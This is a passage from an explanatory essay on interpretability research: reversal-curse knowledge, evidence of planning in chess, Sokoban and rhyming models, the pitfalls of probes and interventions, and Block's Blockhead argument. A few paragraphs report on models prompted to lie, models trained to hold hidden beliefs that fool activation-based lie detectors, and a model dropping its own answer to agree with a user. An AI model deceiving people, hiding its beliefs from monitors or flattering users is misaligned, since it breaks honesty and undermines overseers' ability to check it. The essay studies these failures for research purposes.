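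Models fail other two-step questions because the middle step is missing or comes too late. If a model works out "Texas" in a late layer, it may already have passed the layers that could have supplied "Austin". It could then answer each question separately and still fail the combined one, so the failure is weak evidence that it lacks either fact. Training can make a difference here too. Pengxiao Lin and two co-authors used identity statements to help models combine facts they had learned separately, and Ma and colleagues took the idea from them.

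### What does knowledge require?

One could argue from the reversal curse that the models never knew the facts. Knowing that Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film means grasping that the name and the description refer to the same person. Identity is symmetric, so anyone who grasps this can infer that the director of the film is Daphne Barrington. The fine-tuned models could not produce the name when given the film, so on this argument they had only learned to produce one phrase after another.

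The argument applies only to statements that remain true when reversed. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". Tom Cruise is an actor, but a model that answered "Tom Cruise" whenever someone mentioned an actor would be wrong. Berglund and colleagues avoided this by inventing descriptions that each fit only one person.

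A common reply is that people also recall things more easily in one direction than the other. Most people can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, but nobody concludes from this that they don't know it. Berglund and colleagues cite experiments in which people found it harder to recall material in reverse, and one in which changing the material's visual and spatial features affected only backward recall. Some psychologists think forward and backward recall use different mechanisms.

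The comparison with people is only a partial defence of the models. Much of this research concerns lists, and reciting a list backwards is a different task from drawing a simple inference. Berglund and colleagues also know of no human case as extreme as their result with models, in which learning a fact in one order gave no advantage at all in the other. Someone who had just learned who directed a film might forget the name, but would usually do better than chance.

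A better reply distinguishes inferring from recalling. The argument assumes that a person who knows a fact is ready to draw its consequences. That is reasonable when the person has the fact in mind, and models can likewise reverse facts in the prompt almost perfectly. But they lack a way to recall a fact learned in training when the question starts from the other end. People sometimes have this problem too. A film fan who can name Tom Cruise's mother might not recognize the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", but it would be odd to say that the fan had never known who his mother was.

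Beckmann and Queloz take a more generous view, that a model has a form of understanding when it has learned how things are connected in the world. In their view, its statements then express an internal link and are not just probable strings of words. In their simplified example, a strong weight leads from a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to a feature for being in San Francisco. The editing experiments are evidence that such links exist. But a weight like this does not lead back from San Francisco to the bridge, so the link they describe is one-way.

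Calderon and colleagues set a stricter standard. Let *g*(*q*) be the share of a model's answers to question *q* that are correct. They say that the model knows a fact if

*g*(*q*) > 0.5 for every *q* in a set of four questions,

two in each direction. This is useful for measuring how reliable a model is, but it is too strict as an account of knowledge, since the film fan would fail it.

A conflicting belief in the prompt can also keep a model from using a fact. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that correctly place the 2026 World Cup final in New Jersey but may give Los Angeles as the real location after reading that someone called James believes it is there. In Pythia-1B, switching off a few attention heads reduced accuracy on such questions about the real fact from 78% to 21%, while the model became better at reporting what the other person believed. These heads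 seem to help the model give the correct fact when the text mentions a conflicting belief. A wrong answer may therefore come from a conflict with the prompt rather than a missing fact.

The evidence supports crediting a model with knowing a fact in a particular direction. GPT-4 knew who Tom Cruise's mother was in the sense that it could recall her name when asked about him, and could infer that he was her son when its prompt named her as his mother. The reversal tests show that a model that can state a fact in one direction can't always recall it in the other. Edits to one association carry over to new wordings and related statements, so neither the internal findings nor the failed reversals show that the model was only repeating a sentence. GPT-5 can recall many facts on Wikipedia in both directions, so the restriction to one direction is unnecessary for those. For an obscure fact that the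 training text gave in only one order, a correct answer is good evidence that the model can recall it in that order but poor evidence that it can in the other.

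## Has planning been found inside networks that seem to plan?

Claude 3.5 Haiku derives Austin from Dallas through an intermediate step, Texas, that never appears in its output. Planning also takes hidden steps, but they have to represent things the system has not done yet. A chess program that sacrifices a knight and then gives checkmate may have foreseen the mate, or it may have learned that such sacrifices tend to win in similar positions. Similarly, a language model could write most of a line of verse before choosing a rhyming word that fits. Good moves and neat rhymes are therefore weak evidence of planning, because a learned reaction to the current position or line could produce them too.

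### What would count as evidence

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning. The system must form sequences of possible future actions, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the sequences must influence its actions. To test for planning, researchers look for internal states that represent future steps, then alter those states and see whether the current choice changes.

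In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a language model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word that affects its output in two ways. The representation must cause the model to produce that word, which they call forward planning, and to choose earlier words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning. Reading a future step from the activations does not by itself show that a model is planning. They give the example of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, whose later outputs a probe could predict even though counting takes no plan.

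The simplest case is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model needs some information about the next noun. Qwen-3 14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, usually chose correctly, and features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Switching off such features made it worse at choosing "an". This meets both conditions, but the plan reaches only one word past the article. Neither standard requires the network to intend anything.

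### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine at the time. Leela normally combines a network with a search program that tries out moves. The researchers used only the network, which assigns each legal move a probability in one pass through its 15 layers, so any look-ahead had to happen inside those layers.

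They began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning move. To remove puzzles that a simple reaction might solve, they discarded any in which a much smaller network gave one of the winner's moves more than a 10% probability. From the rest, they kept the roughly 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and in which the opponent's reply was easy to predict. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4.

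Leela has a separate list of activations for each square. If it looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered version of each position, for example with one pawn added, in which the winning move no longer worked. They copied the activations for one square from the altered position into Leela's run on the original, and measured the change in the log odds of the right move,

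ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the move's probability. In layer 10, doing this for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the square of the first move and the altered square, the most sensitive other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

A probe could also predict where the piece would land on the third move. Given the square of the first move, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

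Leela also seems to use the consequences of having a piece on a square it has not yet reached. The two earlier results don't establish this, because Leela might only have learned that a knight sacrifice works when a rook can get to a square like h4, without computing what the rook would do there. Another experiment makes that explanation less likely. Some of Leela's attention heads follow the moves of one kind of piece. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land. In 60% of the puzzles, blocking the matching heads in this way lowered the log odds of the right first move by at least 1.5, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

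The puzzles are far from typical chess positions. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this depends heavily on the position.

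Leela can also look ahead and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose at a given layer if the remaining layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, and probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy. The last layers had mostly replaced a sacrifice or an attack with a quieter move. When they weakened the network's response to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

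Luck does not explain all the right moves in earlier layers, though it may explain some, since those layers play much worse chess than the whole network. Jenner and colleagues had found a single attention link that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Sandmann and colleagues cut this link in puzzles where look-ahead was detectable and the right move still ranked first just before the final layer. In 29.9% of these puzzles, the right move no longer ranked first after the cut. At least some of Leela's mistakes are therefore lapses in performance, and a failed puzzle is weak evidence that it did not look ahead.

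### Reading and changing plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of what its actions would do. Its network runs three layers three times before every move and carries its activations over to the next move. Arthur Guez and others had already found that agents of this design solve more levels if they have to wait before moving, which suggests planning but is only behavioural evidence.

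Bush and colleagues trained probes on the agent's internal activations to predict, for each square on the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the routes grew forwards from a box or backwards from a target, and the agent gave up a route that turned out to be blocked. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the routes predicted its later actions better.

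The researchers then changed the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally took the short route. They added the direction that a probe had learned for "never" to the activations of the squares along the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to those at the start of the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6% of the box levels. Adding random directions of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of the levels, respectively.

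The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans was the weakest part of this case, because it came from selected examples. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, strengthened it by working out part of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They found groups of activations, one value per square, in which a high value means a box on that square will move in a certain direction. The network's weights extend a route square by square. At an obstacle the values become negative, and the same weights spread the negative values back along the route. This erases the route's last few steps and lets another route take over.

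Preventing these groups from carrying information over from earlier moves cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when the same was done to the other groups. Taufeeque and colleagues also used their account to get the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level. They did this by making the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong.

It is fair to say that these agents plan when they play Sokoban, because the evidence covers all three conditions. The network's design helps, since its activations have the same layout as the board and it can revise them many times. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

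### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The Anthropic researchers who traced the Dallas example also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed as well as the rhyme, so the model had been using "rabbit" to choose the words that led up to it.

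Suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" while adding one for "green" changed the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. Some of these lines led up to the new word well, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Others did not, such as "who tried to be helpful and green", in a poem about a bot named Claude. A line like the second is evidence of forward planning but hardly of backward planning.

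The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues point out in *What's the plan?* (2026) that outsiders cannot reproduce the study because the model is proprietary.

### The search in open models

Attempts to find the same mechanism in open models have had mixed results. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot line to Google's Gemma-2-2B, which continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model seems to have improvised. The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to write code to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which meant writing a "1"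 a few tokens later. Suppressing a feature for "1" made the model close the bracket early and leave out the sorting instruction.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the line-break result in four models with at most 2.6 billion weights. Adding a rhyme word's feature at the line break usually made the model start the new line with that word, without changing the rhyme. Because Jacopin had selected features by the words they promote, this test could miss a plan stored in another form. A further test avoided this by replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin interprets this as a limit on how far the Claude result generalises, not as a refutation.

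Larger models do not necessarily use the line break either. Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from three families in *Where's the Plan?*. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break. The researchers then replaced the activations at either the last word of the first line or the line break with those from a poem whose first line ended in a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they did this in every layer.

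| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. The high figures for the last word are not evidence of planning, because a model that improvises also has to look back at that word to make the rhyme. Even Gemma-3-27B's result doesn't settle whether the model had chosen a word by the line break or had only copied the required sound there.

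Maar and colleagues are more positive, concluding that all 23 of the open models they tested plan to some extent, even those with only a billion weights. They steered each model towards a new rhyme at the end of the first line and checked whether the rest of the second line changed to suit it. Gemma2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards words like "night" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers then deleted the first line and the final word and had the model finish the second line again. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one, which would not happen if the model ignored the rhyme until the last word.

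Hanna and Ameisen's test on Qwen-3 models gave a mostly negative answer. Steering often changed the rhyme in the larger models, but the steered lines led to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. The two results are compatible if the models prepare for a rhyme only in the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme mostly affect words near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features for particular rhyme words that became active shortly before phrases such as "in the night". If a model writes "in the" because "night" is coming, it has planned the phrase but not the whole line.

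### "It plans" or something narrower?

The evidence best supports the claim that Leela represents likely future moves and uses them in some difficult positions. To say that it plans in Bush and colleagues' sense, we would also want evidence that it compares lines of play and chooses between them, and Cruz's result is only a step towards that. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before it writes a line and then writes towards it, which is planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but only over a single line of verse. In Gemma-2-2B, the internal evidence weakens the case for inferring a plan from a good rhyme, though the model does seem to plan when it writes code.

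The experiments on Othello-GPT found no evidence that it plans by playing out future moves. It needs only the present position to predict legal moves, and because its training games were random, learning to look ahead would have helped it little.

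## How far can the internal findings themselves be trusted?

A probe, like the networks it is used to study, can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. An intervention can also change a network's output in the expected way without affecting the mechanism the network normally uses. Either problem can make a finding look like a defeater when it is not one.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

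Suppose a probe can predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence from a language model's activations. The model may have computed the part of speech, or the activations may only identify the word and the probe may have learned from its training examples that "dog" is usually a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them.

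Control tasks test how well a probe can memorise. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which stays the same in every sentence. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
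|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could have memorised most of its answers, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, possibly because words are easier to identify from the first.

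One objection is that accuracy on random tags depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from an untrained model. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the activations identify words well, not that the probe is too powerful. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how briefly the labels can be described to someone who already has the activations.

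Researchers still use control tasks, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes as a check on probes. A control is most useful when it matches a shortcut the probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer. Copying states from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels that only position could predict. All 50 real probes did better than their controls.

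### Does a model take a sentence to be true?

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to classify sentences as true or false from a language model's activations. The probes also worked on topics missing from their training data, which suggested that the model itself encoded whether a sentence was true. If so, researchers could find out what a model represents as true without relying on what it writes.

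Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell from 81–83% to 37–41% on scientific facts, and from 72–77% to 43–56% on statements about companies. Five of the six results were worse than guessing. Adding negated sentences about another topic to the training data raised accuracy to 53–63%.

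They also tested a method by Collin Burns and others that needs no labels. It gives a probe pairs consisting of a sentence *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, and trains the probe's outputs *p* to minimise

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))².

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe can make both terms small by calling every sentence without "not" true and every sentence with it false. In two of the three layers tested, the probes had learned to do roughly this, even though the method includes a step meant to prevent it. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

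Requiring more logical consistency would not fully solve the problem. The probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to 1. A probe could therefore track whether a sentence is both true and commonly believed, and still be consistent.

The probes' failure on negations weakened the case that the model believed the sentences they labelled true. It did not show that the model had no beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann leave open the empirical question of whether it had any.

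Later work partly restored the case for truth probes. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest that a probe may pick up how closely two things are associated. Paris and France are closely associated, which correlates with truth in sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and with falsehood in sentences like "The city of Paris is not in France". Training on both kinds of sentence makes this feature useless to the probe. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers then correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish translations as true or false.

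Marks and Tegmark also shifted the activations of false sentences along the truth direction. In LLaMA-2-13B, this closed as much as 85% of the gap between how the model labelled false and true sentences. But a direction learned from probable and improbable text closed 70% of the gap, even though it was a poor guide to truth overall. A large effect on the output is therefore not enough to show that a direction encodes truth.

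Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negations with two directions. Let *τ* be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let *q* be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The activations are then approximately

*a* = *μ* + *τt*_G + *τqt*_P,

where *μ* is the average for the topic. The general direction *t*_G always points from false to true, but *t*_P reverses when the sentence contains a negation. A linear probe trained only on affirmative sentences may learn the sum *t*_G + *t*_P. Its score for a negated sentence, measured from the topic's average, is then

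*τ*(*t*_G + *t*_P)·(*t*_G − *t*_P) = *τ*(|*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²).

If *t*_P is longer than *t*_G, the score has the wrong sign and the probe does worse than guessing. This explanation of Levinstein and Herrmann's result is simplified, because their probes were nonlinear. A classifier that separates the two directions was 94% accurate on simple sentences and 95% accurate on lies that models told in more realistic scenarios.

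Learning to tell true statements from false ones can also help a language model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) note that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. A one-layer transformer trained on text with this pattern learned to separate true from false. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesises that the negation problem depends more on the model than on the choice of probe.

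In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, such as definitions, facts and events in fiction. The probes transferred well from one kind to another, but barely beat guessing when a model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on every kind of example worked on all of them, so the model encodes something general. But moving the activations along this general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while moving them along more specialised directions improved the answers. The model may therefore encode the general direction without using it to produce its answers.

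*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports a more favourable result: moving a premise along a truth direction affects the conclusion's position along that direction, so such directions seem to play some part in inference. But they also respond to context that should not affect whether a sentence is true.

The evidence suggests that language models encode whether many simple sentences are true, or something close to truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the models encode truth or what is commonly believed. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, add that probes cannot show whether a model believes a claim or only accepts it for some purpose, as a lawyer might accept a client's story. Acceptance changes with the practical stakes, so they propose varying the stakes and observing what the model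 does.

### Interventions that open a new path

Interventions can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that simply outputs its input *x*. It has three internal units with the values

(*x*, 0, *x*),

and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third does all the work.

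Suppose the input is 3 and researchers want the network to behave as if it were 5. They could set the third unit to 5, or they could change only the activations' component along the direction (1, 1, 0), giving it the value it has when the input is 5. The second method changes the units from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. This gives the intended output, although it leaves the third unit unchanged and uses a path that is normally inactive.

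Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed something to", where the right next word is "Mary". They searched one MLP layer for a direction that would make the model treat the names as if they had appeared in the opposite order. Changing the activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Replacing the whole layer's activations did not reduce the preference.

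Interventions can still be informative, because this last check can expose the illusion. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that passed the check. It lies in the running list of activations that every layer adds to, and removing the part of it that mattered least reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. They also concede that in the three-unit network, the distinction between the real path and the illusory one depends on how the units are described. The distinction is better justified in GPT-2, which has separate components such as MLP layers.

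The problem is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction produces the output they want. The simpler interventions on Othello-GPT are at less risk, because researchers took the directions from probes trained to read the board and applied them to the running list of activations. Fact editing is at more risk, and inactive paths may explain why edits can succeed in layers that do not store the fact.

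An intervention that has no effect can mislead in the opposite direction. Makelov and colleagues cite work in which backup components took over when researchers disabled the usual ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a network needs the information. The recommendation in its title is to train a new probe afterwards.

### Several algorithms for one network

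The results of even a sound intervention may fit more than one explanation. Imagine a network that reports whether exactly one of two switches is on, using an internal state that records whether none, one or both are on. It might count the switches that are on and check whether the total is one, or it might work out whether at least one is on and whether both are on, then combine the answers. Copying the state from one case to another changes the output exactly as both explanations predict. Maxime Méloux and others showed in 2025 that this problem is general, since researchers can match many algorithms to the same network.

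Williams and colleagues reply that a complex system need not have one correct description. Biologists explain an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know, and interpretability researchers can choose the descriptions that help them predict and control a network. This is a good reply when the descriptions are compatible, and both descriptions of the switch network support the same judgement of what it can do. But if one account of a network implied that it could add and an equally good account implied that it could not, neither would be a defeater until a further test distinguished between them.

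*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more serious problem. To claim that a network runs a certain algorithm, researchers need a mapping from its activations to the algorithm's steps. They test the mapping by replacing the activations for one step with those from another input and checking whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. The paper proves, under fairly weak assumptions, that if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task.

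The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that some activations in each layer lead to each possible output. Roughly speaking, a complicated mapping can then identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and select activations that produce it, so researchers would credit the network with a computation that the mapping performs.

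The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues studied Pythia models with random weights, using the same task with names as Makelov and colleagues. These models cannot do the task, yet with nonlinear mappings they matched an algorithm for it perfectly, even on new examples. Testing a mapping on new examples of the same kind is therefore not enough to expose the problem.

Restricting the mapping can help. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after the model had learned the task, so they distinguished a trained network from a random one. Most of the interventions on Othello-GPT, the taxi networks and the Sokoban agent also used fixed linear directions, which leave much less room for this mistake. But a restricted mapping can miss a real representation, as linear mappings did in Othello-GPT until researchers changed the labels from colours to "mine" and "yours". Sutter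 and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be.

### From small networks to agents

The most complete internal evidence comes from small networks with narrow tasks, such as modular addition and board games, where researchers know what a probe should find. In large language models, researchers usually study selected prompts and explain only part of how the model handles them, as in the study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes.

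Finding out what a large model believes is harder than checking a board position. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests of lie detectors on 31 open models with up to a trillion weights. When the models were prompted to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector that relied on activations did much worse on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs. Researchers had verified those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Without that check, a detector that seemed to miss a lie might have been correct, because the model might have believed what it said.

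Ordinary mistakes can also make internal findings unreliable. One set of probes seemed to detect at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. *Did you lie?* (2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73.2%.

An internal study of a language model alone could also miss an ability that an agent built on it has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a harness, the program that writes the model's prompts, calls tools and stores state. If an agent remembers an appointment because the harness saved a note, the memory is not in the model's activations until the harness puts the note into a prompt. The studies of arithmetic, factual recall and rhyme examined models without a harness, so their results do not transfer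 directly to agents.

### Checks for a defeater

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that explanations of networks should be causal and falsifiable. The table lists checks based on these requirements. A finding should pass the checks that apply to it before anyone uses it to overturn a judgement.

| Check | Mistake it can expose |
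|---|---|
| Train the same probe on random labels and on an untrained network | The probe computes the property itself |
| Test the probe where truth, association and other rival properties come apart | The probe reads a correlate |
| Change the activations, and compare the effect with that of random directions | The network does not use the information |
| Remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output | The intervention opens an inactive path |
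| Limit the mapping in advance and try it on a random network | The mapping does the network's work |
| Use the explanation to predict new successes and failures | The explanation fits only the cases that suggested it |

The last check is again behavioural, and behavioural results also need careful interpretation. For example, the random-walk taxi network's low score on the compression test did not mean that it had a bad map.

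Anyone who claims that a network lacks an ability must also explain what the network does instead. For the horse classifier, the explanation was that it relied on photographers' tags. The truth probes' failure on negations offers no such explanation, because it revealed a fault in the probes and left open what the language model had learned.

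## Is a network of stored answers and local rules a Blockhead?

A network can succeed at a task without having the relevant ability if it looks up its answers. A lookup table pairs each possible input with a stored output. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses flawlessly using only such a table, and argued that it has no intelligence. Philosophers call this machine Blockhead. Some real networks also contain stored answers, or local rules that resemble table entries, which raises the question of whether Block's verdict applies to them.

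### The argument

Block argued against the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. The view was inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

Block notes that English has finitely many words and a typist can type only so many in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Suppose that programmers list every conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible, perhaps by writing what his imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine picks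 a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and types its fourth sentence.

This machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, and a longer test would only require a longer list. Yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, as well as on whether it can behave sensibly. Block calls this view psychologism.

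Block rules out only one way of producing behaviour, and he doesn't require intelligent beings to work the way humans do. If Martians talked and traded with us but turned out to have very different psychological mechanisms, he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who seems to be a genius when he plays two chess grandmasters at once but is copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Discovering this undercuts the evidence from his games, though he may still be good at chess. The machine, however, contains only the table and a simple search, so Block concludes that finding the table rebuts the claim that the machine is intelligent.

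### Whose intelligence is it?

Block accepts that the conversation shows the intelligence of the machine's programmers. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. But he denies that this is why the machine is unintelligent. The same machine could in principle come into existence by a cosmic accident, and it would be just as unintelligent because its processing would be just as simple.

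Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, but that alone does not settle whether they only echo it. Block accepts that a machine could have an intelligence of its own, for example if its makers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems.

### Does it matter that nobody could build the table?

An obvious objection is that the machine is impossibly large. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. With 100 sentences in an hour, the number of conversations is

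(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. His reply is that the view he attacks is about what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible.

Daniel Dennett objected that a definition of intelligence can require a system to respond sensibly while avoiding an exponential explosion, in which every additional step multiplies the resources it needs. Block replied that this concedes his point, because the requirement concerns what happens inside the system. He added that if a system must avoid the explosion altogether, people might not count as intelligent, since our brains may only postpone it. If postponing it for long enough is sufficient, some smaller version of his machine might count too.

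The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that the machine is logically possible and unintelligent. But Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, argues that a short test can rule it out in practice. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ possible conversations of *n* characters, and a complete table needs an entry for each. Shieber's generous estimate is that the universe can store 10²⁰⁰ bits. The longest conversation a complete table could cover is therefore about

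log₂ 10²⁰⁰ ≈ 664 characters,

which takes less than a minute to speak.

A machine with a partial table might pass by luck, so Shieber adds a statistical argument. Suppose a machine can handle less than half of all possible conversations, and the judge picks *k* of them at random. The probability that the machine handles at least three quarters of these is below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 when *k* is 100.

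Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) lowers the limit by including the time signals need to cross the store. Even with one bit in every Planck volume, the smallest volume considered physically meaningful, the machine could last only about 27 seconds in a Turing test. With a store one mile in radius and a terabit in every cubic centimetre, it would last less than six seconds.

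These calculations do not refute Block's claim about the concept of intelligence, which Shieber grants is right in principle. But they are more useful than Block's argument for judging existing systems, because they let us use the size of the table as evidence about the mechanism. Like Block, neither Dennett nor Shieber would call a system intelligent after finding that it was a complete table.

### How much can a network store?

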